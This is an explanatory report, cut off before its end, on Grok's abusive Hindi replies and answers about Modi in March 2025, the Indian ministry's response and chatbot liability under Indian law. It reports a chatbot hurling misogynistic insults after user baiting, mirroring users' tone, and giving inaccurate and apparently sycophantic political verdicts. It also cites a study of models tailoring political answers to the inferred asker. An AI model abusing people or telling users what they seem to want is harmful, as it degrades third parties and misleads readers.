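# Grok's abusive Hindi replies and answers about Modi in March 2025, and the Indian government's response

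## What Grok said to Indian users and how the replies came about

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, and is available inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In March 2025 it became a national talking point in India, first by swearing at users in Hindi and then by giving blunt public answers about the country's politicians. Grok 3, then the newest version, had come out on 17 February. xAI and X, which Musk also owned, were separate companies until xAI bought X at the end of March. *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, gives the price as $33 billion.

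Many of the political answers concerned Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014 and leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Users often compared Modi with Rahul Gandhi, the best-known leader of Congress, the main opposition party. Online platforms in India deal with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry). They also have safe harbour, a conditional immunity for what other people post, which does not clearly cover a chatbot that posts under its own account.

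### The exchange of 15 March 2025

The replies depended on a feature that was about a week old. On 7 March, Musk announced "Ask @grok" in a post that KOCPC (2025) reproduced. The feature let anyone tag the chatbot's account under a post and get a public answer there. According to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, it had few restrictions, though Grok did not answer a follow-up request in a test that afternoon.

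On 15 March, an X account called Toka asked Grok for its "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts that follow each other. Grok did not answer until Toka asked again and added a Hindi swear word. Grok's reply, which The Tribune's *X Chatbot Grok spawns meme fest after its Hindi replies* reprinted, opened with a coarse insult built on a word for the female genitals, told the user to relax ("Chill kar"), and listed ten accounts, which it said were ranked by mentions. The BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* described the insults as misogynistic. The extract in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Goes Desi, Unleashes Hindi Slang And Sassy Comebacks* starts at "Chill", after the insult, which makes the post seem milder.

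Grok then posted a Hindi line that The Wire, an Indian news site, translated as "I was just having a little fun". In the BBC's version, Grok also said it had "lost control". The Hindustan Times quoted the line in a headline the same day, according to the dated press list in the OECD's *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media*. The line doesn't explain the earlier reply, because a language model that accounts for what it wrote is generating more text, not consulting a log. One would also expect a joke about having joked in that thread.

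The number of people who saw the exchange is less certain than retellings suggest. The BBC reported two million views, while NDTV's *Grok AI's Use Of Hindi Expletives Triggers Row, Musk Responds With Emoji* (2025), published on 22 March, reported "thousands". Neither outlet said when it counted, and the BBC's sentence could refer to either the insult or the later line about having fun.

Other users learned from this and began to bait Grok into using slang. The news agency PTI wrote in Telangana Today's *Indian IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang, abuses* (2025) that the abuse came "after provocation by users". By 20 March, the ministry was in contact with X.

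### The political answers

Grok became known for its political answers after a satirical account asked it who was honest, Modi or Gandhi. Grok again took a while to reply, and other users called it a coward. Five minutes after the question, according to Kapoor, it replied that it was "not afraid of anyone" and added, "The user asked for one name on honesty: Rahul Gandhi." It cited "public perception trends" and Gandhi's lighter "baggage on transparency issues", which are claims about reputation, and gave no evidence about either politician's truthfulness. Most retellings left out these reasons and reported only that Grok had named Gandhi.

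Further answers followed within days, and The Wire collected many of them with the questions attached:

- On schooling, Grok gave Gandhi the "edge on formal education with Harvard and Cambridge degrees" and called Modi's claims "sketchy". When a user joked that federal investigators would be at its door by morning, it replied that it was "not scared of any raids". The answer is partly wrong: Gandhi studied at Harvard but left without a degree.
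- Asked whether Modi's interviews are scripted, Grok called the prime minister "a PR machine" whose answers "rarely stray from the narrative".
- One user asked which politicians and news channels Grok would jail for spreading communal hatred, "communal" being the Indian term for hostility between religious communities. Another swore at it for staying silent. Grok answered in Hindi that research says Modi, home minister Amit Shah and two other BJP politicians spread such hatred but that convictions are rare, and it named three television channels as well.

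The News Minute's *AI vs BJP* presented that last reply as a list of the people Grok would arrest. In The Wire's text, the reply names people Grok accused of spreading hatred and describes enforcement as weak, but does not explicitly say that Grok would jail anyone.

The best-known label, Modi as "India's most communal politician", is less well documented. The Wire quotes it from a later post, in which Grok was explaining to a user why their feed was full of talk about the BJP being in trouble. Grok wrote that it had used the phrase, and linked it to the 2002 riots in Gujarat, the state Modi then governed. Grok's account of its own earlier output could be wrong, but the later post did put the label in public.

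Grok also drew up lists of accounts that it said spread fake news. According to The News Minute, these included the editor of the news agency ANI, a BJP politician, and the right-wing outlets OpIndia and Swarajya. Grok's answers about its owner, Musk, varied within the same week. Headlines of 18 March in the OECD's list reported that Grok had named him as the top spreader of misinformation on X. When the BBC asked a similar question that Thursday, Grok called him "a strong contender" but added, "I can't crown him just yet".

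Government supporters soon began asking Grok questions too. Pratik Sinha, who founded the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, told the BBC that the right wing had responded with questions about Gandhi and that it had become competitive. But Waghre wrote in *X in India* (2025) that Grok became a focal point of Indian political debate because of replies that seemed to dispute right-wing and far-right narratives. Much of the traffic was not political. The Delhi Police account asked whether Grok had ever had a traffic ticket, and after prodding from users Grok replied that it was "a digital AI, not a Delhi driver!"

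### Why the replies took this form

In several of these exchanges, a question went unanswered, a taunt followed, and Grok's reply took up the taunt. This happened partly because Grok was slow. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median wait of 2.68 minutes in a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. *Fact-check?* (2026) measured a median of 59 seconds in a later set of posts. A wait of a few minutes in public is long enough for people to start jeering, and the jeers became part of what Grok was answering.

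Grok's persona also contributed to the replies. The BBC noted that Musk had promised an edgy, "anti-woke" chatbot with humour borrowed from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and had advertised it as the "most fun AI in the world!" An earlier version, Grok-2 Mini, had a "Fun Mode" that described itself as "edgy". Its switch disappeared in December 2024, but users could still turn the mode on by typing a request, according to *Just Asking Questions* (2025). Toka did not type such a request, and no public evidence connects Fun Mode to the account that answered in March.

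There is better evidence that Grok imitated users' tone. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025 and ran an automatic toxicity detector over Grok's replies. It flagged 366 replies (0.09%), and three people read them all to see what had led to each. Toxic replies were rarely unprompted, and mostly came after users told Grok to play a character or used profanity that Grok copied. In one thread, a user asks why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water, then swears at Grok, which gives a correct explanation about muscle proteins in heavily profane language. This closely resembles the Toka exchange, but in English. In both, Grok did what the user asked and copied the user's tone. Another English reply in the paper calls a user a "dipshit" and refers to 17 March 2025 as "today", so Grok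 was also abusive in English during the week of the Indian uproar.

The 0.09% rate is not reassuring about India, though. Migliarini and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because the sample leans towards English and X may have removed the worst replies before they collected it. The detector's multilingual version was also trained on seven languages, none of them Hindi, so it could easily have missed Grok's insult to Toka.

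Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025. According to a statement in xAI's voice, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the cause was particular lines in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each user's message. One line told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them. Another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The company had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and concluded that the one about tone made Grok go along with unsavoury posts earlier in a thread. This explanation fits the March replies very well, but the evidence for it comes from July.

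xAI has not published the prompt Grok used in March. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company began publishing its prompts only in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* carried extracts from the instructions for the public reply account, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI could have written that wording at any point up to May, so it may not account for the Modi answers. The published history has also had gaps since then; Willison noticed that one of the lines blamed in July was missing from it. Grok's answers also depend on more than the prompt. The Decoder reported that by April Grok had stopped repeating its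 criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, although by xAI's account the prompt had not changed. Even a complete copy of the March instructions might therefore not explain the answers about Modi.

Grok 3 could also draw on current X posts and web searches, and Kapoor noted that most of its answers to DW referred to media reports and posts on X. An answer based on "public perception trends" may therefore summarize what people were posting that week, including posts about Grok.

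The last factor was the form of the questions. "Who is honest, Modi or Gandhi?" allows only one name as an answer, and Grok mentioned this constraint in its reply. Another user asked which politician was "infamous for snooping" on a businessman's daughter, which presupposed an old allegation against Shah. Grok named Shah and added that he had dismissed the affair as politics. Users elsewhere asked similar questions. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce a Nigerian thread in which someone asks Grok to choose between President Tinubu and two rivals on competence and credibility, and Grok picks the opposition's Peter Obi by a "narrow edge". xAI later addressed such questions in the prompt for Grok 4, the next major version. As reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), the prompt allowed the chatbot to ignore a format that a user tries to force on a subjective political question.

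Commentators attributed the answers to Grok's training data, which nobody outside the company has examined. Nikhil Pahwa, who edits the technology policy site MediaNama, told the BBC that the discourse was "overblown" because Grok trains on all of X and so reproduces how people talk there, including the abuse. Joyojeet Pal, who studies political social media at the University of Michigan, noted that the dominant voices on X lean right, but suggested that Grok's wider training data is probably more balanced and often contradicts them.

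Pahwa's account could explain the swearing, but it fits the politics badly. If Pal is right about X, a chatbot that simply echoed the loudest part of the platform would probably have praised Modi. Pal's account could explain the political answers but does little to explain the insults. Both accounts are plausible inferences.

### Candour and bias

Admirers thought Grok was saying what other chatbots would not. Sinha told the BBC that rivals "are programmed to give politically correct answers" and that Grok seemed to lack the filter. Thorbecke, in a column that the Deccan Herald carried, put one of the viral prompts to ChatGPT, which also answered that Gandhi was more honest than Modi. When asked to go deeper, ChatGPT gave a longer, more measured reply, with links to Indian media that praised Modi's integrity. This was only one prompt on one occasion, but it casts doubt on the idea that the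 verdict was peculiar to Grok. Much of the boldness came from the demand for a single name. Grok differed in that it answered in public, in slang, in a thread full of people waiting for the reply.

Language models in general also don't seem to favour Gandhi's side. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) systematically tested models on Indian parties and leaders. The results were balanced for Modi and mostly negative for the two Gandhis in the test. The BJP drew both the most positive and the most negative associations of any party. A lean that appears when someone on X asks for a single name can disappear or reverse under another method.

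A chatbot's political answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six leading models standard American political questionnaires and varied only the stated identity of the person asking. All six leaned left by default but moved to the right of centre when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Pahwa similarly told The News Minute in 2025 that chatbots try to match what a user expects. If Grok did this in Hindi, the answers Modi's critics got partly reflected their own views. Comparing the answers that BJP supporters and their opponents got to the same questions would test this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

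Some of Grok's candid answers were also inaccurate. Kapoor asked Grok questions about India, told it to be "brief, accurate and unfiltered", and printed DW's corrections beneath the answers. Grok claimed that communal violence had fallen 7% since 2017. Official crime data show a fall until 2019 and a rise in 2020, and one research centre counted an 84% jump in 2024. Grok ranked India 159th in the world for press freedom in one answer, which was correct, and 150th in another. It also wrote of "cracks" after the 2024 election as if they were in the country's democracy, but the media reports it drew on were referring to the BJP's popularity or the opposition's unity. It gave an unemployment rate of 8% in three answers, including those on free speech and on whether India might ban Grok. The wrong figures on violence and press freedom both flattered the government that Grok was supposedly trying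 to embarrass, so the errors look more like carelessness than a campaign.

Larger studies of Grok's accuracy on X came later and are not about India. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers in 54.5% of cases, while they agreed with each other in 64.0%. The requests in the study were all in English. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) mentions earlier errors about the conflict between India and Pakistan.

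No systematic sample exists of what Grok told Indians about politics in March 2025. The well-known answers are the ones that users picked out and newspapers reprinted. Such attention was unusual, judging by Bobek and colleagues' random sample, in which the median reply got 44 views and no likes. Of all prompts, 6.3% were in Hindi, and 38% of exchanges touched on politics, but the study does not report how the two overlap or assess whether the replies were accurate. It therefore can't be used to work out how often Grok praised Modi, hedged, or gave no answer.

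The episode was possible because users could question Grok publicly under posts, but access to that feature has since narrowed. In March 2026, a year after the launch, Hüseynzadə (2026) reported in *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X* that only subscribers paying $8 a month or more could still use it.

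## The government's contact with X and the free speech dispute

The public learned of the IT ministry's reaction to Grok through a few news reports between 19 and 21 March 2025. All the officials they quote are unnamed, and only one newspaper reported the most alarming claim, that users might face criminal action.

### 19 to 22 March 2025

On Wednesday 19 March, The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* cited unnamed PTI sources as saying that the ministry was "in touch" with X to find out why Grok had used abusive language, and that X was engaging with the ministry. Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) and Storyboard18's *MeitY in contact with X over Grok's controversial responses* relayed a fuller account from the business channel CNBC-TV18, published the same day and also based on unnamed sources. According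 to both, the government wanted an explanation of the replies and information about the data used to train Grok.

The financial news agency Informist published a different version that evening. Singh (2025), in *Govt seeks clarifications from xAI following controversial responses by Grok*, reported that the government had put these questions to xAI after Grok's statements about Modi and the BJP. xAI had trained the model, but the sources may have treated X and xAI as the same company.

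Grok posted that the government had asked X about its "replies & training data", and Inc42 quoted this as the chatbot's response to the controversy. The post doesn't confirm that the government did so, because Grok could search the news and may have been repeating it. The time given in the post is 10:24 a.m. Pacific, or 10:54 p.m. in India, an hour and a half after Informist's story.

On Thursday 20 March, a senior official told the Economic Times that the ministry was "deeply engaged" with X. Reports differ on what the official said next. Lokmat Times' *'Mind Your Grok'* (2025) quotes the official as saying "We are hoping for speedy action", while Greater Kashmir's *India may take criminal action against 'Provocative' Queries* (2025) says officials "expect swift action", which is closer to an instruction. Another government source told PTI that X could probably be held responsible for Grok's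 output, but called this a personal view.

By the evening, officials were playing the matter down. In ANI's *Meity has not sent any notice to X or Grok* (2025), a source said the ministry was only talking to X and Grok "to understand what law it is violating", which implies that Grok had broken some law. According to The Wire, an official quoted in The Hindu said more cautiously that the ministry was examining "if any law has been violated".

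The Hindustan Times story, *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* (Agrawal, 2025), ran in print on Friday 21 March. One unnamed official told Agrawal that the ministry wanted to understand why Grok could produce profanity in Indian languages, including Hindi typed in Latin letters. The official said the ministry had sent X no formal communication. The Hindu also reported that the objections were mainly about profanity.

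The threat to users appeared in that day's Times of India, and later accounts of it differ. According to Greater Kashmir, official sources told the newspaper that questions which provoke inflammatory answers could lead to criminal action against both the user and the platform. The Wire wrote that the government had told X this directly. Waghre noted that it was unclear whether the official had raised the idea or was answering a reporter's question. The published accounts don't settle whether this was a warning to X or a speculative reply to a journalist, which would be much less serious.

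Musk's only reported reaction was a laughing emoji, which he posted on 22 March in reply to the BBC's article about Grok in India, according to NDTV. The article was mostly about the viral replies and mentioned the ministry in one sentence near the end, so the emoji is poor evidence of what Musk thought of the government.

The government's contact with X is the best supported part of this record because several newsrooms reported it separately. ANI and the Hindustan Times both reported that there was no notice. Two outlets reported the request for training data, but they disagree about who received it. The ministry's motive is harder to establish. Officials told two newspapers that profanity was the problem, but Singh tied the questions to Grok's remarks about Modi. Lokmat Times wrote, without giving a source, that the government had learned of the replies through the BJP.

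### What informal contact leaves out

Section 69A of India's IT Act gives the government a formal procedure for ordering platforms to block online content on listed grounds. The digital rights group SFLC.in explains in its *Statement on Opaque and Arbitrary Takedowns of Online Speech* that the Supreme Court upheld this power because the reasons for an order must be in writing, so that a court can review them. Twitter had specific orders to challenge when it went to court in 2022, though it lost and the court made it pay 5 million rupees (about $58,000).

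A formal notice also commits the ministry to a position. In January 2026, the ministry sent X a notice over sexual images made with Grok and demanded a report within 72 hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Warns Users Of Grok AI Against Creating Illegal Content*. Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026) quotes the notice's warning that X could lose its exemption from liability.

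Conversations like those of March 2025 produce no written order. Officials tell a company that they are unhappy, and the company decides how much conflict with the government it will risk. If it then makes its chatbot's answers more cautious, the government can truthfully say that it ordered nothing. There are no published reasons to dispute and no decision to appeal, and users may never learn why the answers changed.

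This only works if the company believes that worse could follow, and X had reason to believe so. In May 2021, police visited Twitter's Delhi offices after it labelled an Indian politician's tweets "manipulated media" (Prakash, 2025, *X is taking the Indian government to court over content moderation tools*). In April 2023, Musk said he would rather comply with Indian law than risk having employees jailed.

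The formal route is less transparent than this contrast suggests. Waghre writes that in February 2024 X disagreed with some Indian orders but said the law stopped it from publishing them. Users affected by Section 69A orders often get only a generic message that their post has been "withheld in India", according to CADE's *IFF raises concerns over social media takedowns*, which summarises a statement by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes the same problem in March 2026. A formal order therefore helps the platform, which can challenge it in court, much more than it helps the person who wrote the post.

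The talks may also have been innocent. A regulator that doesn't understand a new product has good reason to ask about it before sending legal threats, and an informal question may be gentler than a notice. There is also no public evidence that the contact changed Grok's answers. When Kapoor interviewed the chatbot for an article published on 9 April, it named the BJP and its allies as the greatest threat to Indian democracy, although DW had asked it to be "unfiltered".

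### Bard, Gemini and the 2024 advisory

The government had criticised Google's chatbots much more publicly. In November 2023, an X user posted a screenshot in which Google Bard declined to summarise an article from an Indian website because the source was "biased" and "unreliable". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for IT, replied publicly. *Platforms with algo biases not protected under IT rule* (Mishra, 2023) quotes him as saying that biased search results, algorithms and AI models violate Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, that safe harbour would not protect the platforms, and that aggrieved people could file police complaints against them.

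In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Bard's successor, whether several leaders, including Modi, were fascists. Scroll's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* reproduces the answers. Gemini wrote that Modi had been accused of policies that some experts call fascist, and cited the BJP's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. It called the question complex and contested when asked about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and suggested a Google search when asked about Donald Trump. The complaint that it treated the leaders unequally was fair, but later accounts, including The Wire's, say wrongly that Gemini called Modi a fascist outright.

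Chandrasekhar called the answer a direct violation of Rule 3(1)(b) and of several provisions of criminal law. The rule lists kinds of content, such as obscene or illegal material, that platforms must keep users from sharing. Waghre points out that the minister did not explain how either chatbot had broken it. A rule about what users share does not obviously cover a statement by a company's own chatbot that experts disagree about a politician. The policy researcher Pranesh Prakash also noted that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of a fixed bias.

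Google said that it had worked quickly on the problem and conceded that Gemini might not be reliable on current events and politics. The minister replied that "unreliable does not exempt you from law", The Tribune reported. *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*, from afaqs!, cites an Indian Express report that the government would send Google a notice.

On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory to platforms. One clause, quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*, caused an uproar by requiring companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* lists other demands, including a compliance report within 15 days and labels on AI output that could pass for misinformation. Start-ups warned that the advisory could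 put them out of business, and Chandrasekhar said on X that it applied only to large platforms. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, notes that the advisory defined neither "platform" nor "unreliable" and was not legislation.

The ministry replaced the advisory two weeks later. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the report, and instead asked companies to label unreliable models. Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of agility. But the revision also widened the threat of prosecution. IAPP notes that it named users as well as platforms among those who could be prosecuted for non-compliance. The idea of holding users responsible, which seemed startling in the Times of India a year later, was already in a ministry document. ANI's sources said in March 2025 that earlier advisories were still valid, though IAPP says such advisories are not binding rules.

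### Explanations for the milder response

No minister publicly accused Grok of breaking a particular rule in 2025, and The New Indian Express' *Govt Discusses Content Woes With Grok AI* (2025) reported that the ministry had issued no advisory. Grok's answers about Modi were blunter than Gemini's had been, and Grok also swore at people.

Most commentators attributed the difference to Musk. The Free Press Journal's editorial *User And Elon Musk's AI Abuser* (2025) argued that India would avoid a fight while Trump was threatening tariffs and Musk was one of the most powerful people in Washington. Musk's satellite internet company, Starlink, had just partnered with India's two largest telecom operators, and Tesla hoped to enter the country's car market. Internet Governance Project's *India's Satellite Communications Policy* (2025) confirms that Starlink's effort to enter India, which had stalled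 partly because it refused to disclose its investors, picked up after Modi visited the United States in February. Thorbecke's *How Musk's Grok is being weaponized against Modi* also said that Delhi could no longer act against X as it once had while trying to please its owner.

Waghre cited a Frontline magazine article in which Kalim Ahmed argued that the lack of a strong response was deliberate. Writing about X's lawsuit, Prakash expected Musk's closeness to Trump to soften the consequences for X somewhat but saw no reason for India to treat the company "with kid gloves".

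The idea that Starlink or Trump influenced how the ministry handled Grok is inferred from timing, and no official has said so. There may be more ordinary explanations. The public accusations of 2023 and 2024 both came from Chandrasekhar, who was no longer in the post. The ministry had also embarrassed itself with the 2024 advisory, and the Free Press Journal credits lobbying by the technology industry group NASSCOM with forcing it to retreat from that advisory. Officials who remembered this might have preferred a phone call regardless of who owned the chatbot.

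DT Next's *Grok the truth monkey* asked why Musk had let Grok speak so freely in India just as he was negotiating with Modi's government, hinting that Grok was leverage. But anyone could prompt the replies by tagging Grok, and Grok was also criticising Musk that week, which makes a deliberate pressure campaign seem unlikely.

### The free speech dispute

Waghre's main worry was due process. Officials were openly describing "informal conversations" outside any established procedure and apparently considering action against people for typing questions. Waghre feared that Indian citizens would suffer while the Indian government, the American administration and Musk pursued their own interests. Thorbecke similarly said that the government seemed to be going after users instead of X. This overstates the contrast, since Greater Kashmir reported that the threat covered X as well.

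Apar Gupta, who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Kapoor that Indians are afraid to say some things and feel safer putting them to a chatbot as questions. Pratik Sinha of Alt News told the BBC that Grok was "a new rebel" and that asking it questions "will not put anyone in trouble". That same week, the Times of India reported that asking Grok a question could be a crime. Even if nobody at the ministry meant to act on that threat, the report weakened the protection that Gupta and Sinha described. It may have deterred people who would never call Modi dishonest but might have asked Grok who is honest.

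In the same interview, Gupta also warned that a chatbot can present a small number of reports as a general consensus, and that users may not allow for its errors or its choice of sources. These are reasons to distrust Grok's judgments and to want better journalism, but Gupta did not offer them as a case for removing those judgments.

Nikhil Pahwa thought the row was overblown because Grok was only echoing X. His view weakens the idea of Grok as a dissident, but it does less to answer Waghre, who complained about how officials behaved. That complaint would hold even if Grok's replies were worthless. Sinha also expected people to get bored of Grok soon.

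Nobody argued the government's side at length in March 2025, so it has to be pieced together. PTI's source said that companies had to follow existing guidelines on social media content. In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more generally that platforms must take responsibility for content. On this view, abuse should be treated the same way whoever produces it. If a human user had posted Grok's insult to Toka, X could have faced a complaint, and it would be strange for the same words to gain protection because a company's software wrote them. That is a good argument about the swearing, but it doesn't apply to the answers about Modi's honesty or education. Because the talks left no public record, outsiders can't check whether officials raised only the swearing.

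### Article 19 and whose right is at stake

Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian constitution gives citizens the right to freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to limit that right by law, but the limit must be reasonable and serve one of the listed interests. These are India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence.

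Of the listed grounds for restricting speech, Grok's profanity comes closest to "decency or morality". Embarrassing a prime minister is not on the list. Neither is "inflammatory", the word used in reports of the threat to users, so a prosecutor would have to show something more specific, such as incitement or a danger to public order. A private request to a company is not itself a law. If the request led to less speech, the government would still need a legal basis for it, but someone would first have to prove that the request caused the reduction.

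Article 19 reserves the right to free speech for citizens, so Grok has no rights under it, and X and xAI, as American companies, would find it hard to claim any. Users have the clearest claim, because a question posted on X is the user's own expression even if the answer is not. Punishing someone for asking who is honest would directly restrict that person's speech. The claim is weaker for someone who swears at Grok only to make it abuse a third person. According to The Wire, an official told the Hindustan Times that the prompts behind Grok's replies were not always visible and that the ministry needed to see what users had asked. Checking this is sensible, but it also means looking into what individual citizens typed.

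Readers also have an interest, because Indian courts treat receiving information as part of free expression. How much readers lose when an unreliable chatbot stops answering is debatable. Thorbecke suggests that Grok's criticism of Modi came from writing by lawyers, activists and reporters in its training data. If so, readers could still find the originals, with more effort. Neither users nor readers took part in the ministry's talks with X.

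### The outcome

The talks have no known conclusion. Officials said on 20 and 21 March that they had sent no notice, and Kapoor's article of 9 April mentions neither a notice nor a prosecution. The ministry did not answer DW's emails. The March coverage does not name any user whom the police charged, though a later case is possible. No parliamentary answer about the replies has come to light, and neither X nor xAI has publicly answered the ministry's questions about Grok's training data.

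## Who is liable in Indian law for a chatbot's words

Under Indian law, the user who tagged the account, xAI or X could be liable for Grok's replies of March 2025. One newspaper reported that users might face criminal action, but PTI asked its government source only about X. ThePrint's *X may be held responsible for Grok generated content* reports that the source replied, "Prima facie [at first sight], it seems Yes," and added that this was a personal view that still needed legal scrutiny. The Week's *X responsible for Grok generated content Govt source* carries the same PTI report but opens by saying that X "will be" held responsible. It gives the same quotation, which supports only the weaker claim that X may be held responsible.

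PTI also wrote that the government would soon settle its legal view. The government came closest to doing so sixteen months later, in an answer to Parliament that left the question of liability open.

### Intermediaries and originators

The IT Act distinguishes between those who create electronic messages and those who carry them. Under Section 2(1)(za), the originator of a message is whoever generates it, stores it or sends it to someone else, or causes any of these things to happen. Section 2(1)(w) defines an intermediary as a person who receives, stores or transmits a particular record on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to that record. The Act's examples of intermediaries include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces.

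The definition of originator excludes intermediaries, so nobody can be both for the same message. But the test applies to each record separately, so X could be an intermediary for a user's question and an originator of Grok's answer. A message could also have two originators, one who generated it and another who caused it to be generated.

Section 79(1) protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. Under Section 79(2), the intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or refrain from initiating the transmission, selecting the receiver, and selecting or modifying the information. In both cases it must also observe due diligence, which the IT Rules spell out. It loses the protection if it abets or induces the unlawful act, or if it ignores a valid notice under Section 79(3)(b), the provision at issue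 in X's lawsuit.

Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* cites two Delhi High Court decisions that distinguished passive platforms from active ones, which may forfeit the immunity. In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), a music company sued over songs that users had uploaded. MySpace's software automatically changed the format of uploads and inserted advertisements, but the judges held that this did not amount to modifying the content. In *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018), which concerned a website selling luxury goods, the judge reasoned that a marketplace participates in the sale if it vouches for products or takes charge of packing and delivery.

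The distinction between active and passive intermediaries is contested. In 2020, in a dispute between Amazon and the direct-selling company Amway, two judges of the same court held that Section 79 makes no such distinction. A court that followed them would go straight to the conditions in Section 79(2).

### Grok's insult and its answer about Gandhi

Suppose that someone sued over two of the replies: the Hindi insult to Toka and the answer that chose Gandhi over Modi on honesty.

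The companies would need the replies to count as third-party information. When Grok insulted Toka in March 2025, xAI was still a separate company, so X could argue that it had merely hosted a post from another firm's account. X would find that harder to argue today. Even then, "Ask @grok" was a feature of X, and X's owner had advertised it there. xAI could not make the same argument, because the words came from its own model. It would have to argue that they were really the user's.

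The user's role is strongest in initiating the transmission. Grok posted in these threads only after someone had tagged it, and a company could compare this to a search engine, which returns results only when someone searches. The counterargument is that although Toka started the exchange by tagging Grok with a question, xAI's software produced the insult and sent it in a separate post from Grok's account.

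The companies have a decent argument that they did not select the receiver. Toka chose where to ask, and the answer went to that thread. The satirical account that asked about Gandhi also posted its question publicly and presumably wanted a public answer. The companies had decided in advance that everyone could read the replies, but the same is true of most posts on X, and it would be odd to say that X selects the readers of all of them.

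The rule against selecting or modifying information is much harder to satisfy. Toka supplied a swear word and a request for ten accounts. Grok composed the insult, told Toka to relax, and picked the accounts. The MySpace judgment does not help much here, since MySpace's software changed only the format of a song. The Gandhi answer is also a selection, because the user offered two names and Grok chose one and added its own reasons. An intermediary has to pass all three parts of the test, so failing this one would be enough to lose the protection the test provides.

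The best argument for blaming the user is that the definition of originator covers anyone who causes a message to be generated. Toka swore at Grok, which tended to copy its users' tone, and it swore back. A user who tells Grok to insult a named person in particular words comes even closer to dictating the post. The satirical account did less to cause its reply than either of these users, because it only asked a question. But even when a user causes a reply, xAI has still generated it.

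Section 11 of the Act also favours treating the output as the company's. It attributes an electronic record to the originator if it came from a system the originator had programmed to operate automatically. Parliament wrote that section with electronic commerce in mind, so a court might not extend it to insults. Still, the text of the Act makes immunity for xAI look unlikely in both cases. X's position is less certain and depends on whether a court would treat Grok's account as X's own.

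### What a complainant would still have to prove

Safe harbour is only a defence. A company without it is in roughly the same position as a newspaper, which is answerable for what it prints but doesn't break the law just by printing it. The complainant must still prove an offence or a civil wrong.

Defamation is the most obvious ground for a complaint about the political answers. Criminal defamation in India requires a statement about someone, made with the intention of harming that person's reputation or with knowledge or reason to believe that it will. The law exempts true statements made for the public good and good-faith opinions about the conduct of public servants. Grok's choice of Gandhi implies that Modi is less honest, but a court could easily regard that as an opinion. Its claim that Modi and three other BJP politicians spread communal hatred is a more serious allegation and would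 make a stronger complaint. xAI might also struggle to show good faith, which in Indian criminal law means due care and attention, because nobody had checked the answer.

Grok's insulting reply to Toka was crude but probably lawful under Section 67 of the IT Act, which punishes people who publish obscene material electronically. In *Apoorva Arora v. State* (2024), a case about a web series with a lot of Hindi profanity, the Supreme Court held that vulgar language is not obscene unless it arouses sexual thoughts.

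Indian law also punishes promoting enmity between groups on grounds such as religion or language. Officials might consider applying this law to Grok's remarks about communal hatred, but those remarks criticised politicians, not a religious community, and courts require proof that the speaker intended to stir up hostility.

Intent is hard to prove for most of these charges. Grok has no intentions that the law recognises. Courts can attribute the intentions of the people who run a company to the company itself, but there is no sign that anyone at xAI or X read these replies before they appeared. A user who baits Grok into abusing someone may have a much more obvious intention, despite having less control over the wording. That makes users easier to prosecute than one might expect from Section 79. A civil claim for defamation avoids much of this difficulty because the claimant does not have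 to prove intent. A company that leaves a reply up after a complaint also cannot claim that it was unaware of the reply.

### The January 2026 notice

The ministry held X responsible for sexualised images of women and children made with Grok, but it also wanted users punished. Its notice of 2 January 2026 accused X of failing to meet its due diligence obligations. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the ministry also told X to stop the images at once, audit how Grok processed prompts, and suspend or delete offending users' accounts.

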